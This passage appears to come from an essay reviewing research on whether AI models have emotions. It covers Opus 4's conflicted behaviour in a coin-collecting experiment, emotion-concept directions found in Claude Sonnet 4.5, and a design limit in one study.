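The closest thing to Helm's pattern of emotions comes from one of Tagliabue and Dung's sessions with rewards, in which Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist collecting coins, called its own behaviour "hypocritical" and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. Its response to one event carried over to later choices, but the model could see its earlier diary entries, so it may have been continuing a story about a conflicted character. This was only one session out of ten, and in another Opus 4 went in and out of the room of criticism to collect coins.

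Gilg and colleagues also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect what it writes. On Helm's account, we would also need to know whether these directions work together, so that a model that represents fear about a task goes on to represent relief if the task succeeds and disappointment if it fails. Wang and colleagues accidentally came close to testing this. To save money, they cut each model off 300 tokens into the professional job it had chosen, but the trial ended there, so they could not see whether the interruption affected what the model did next.
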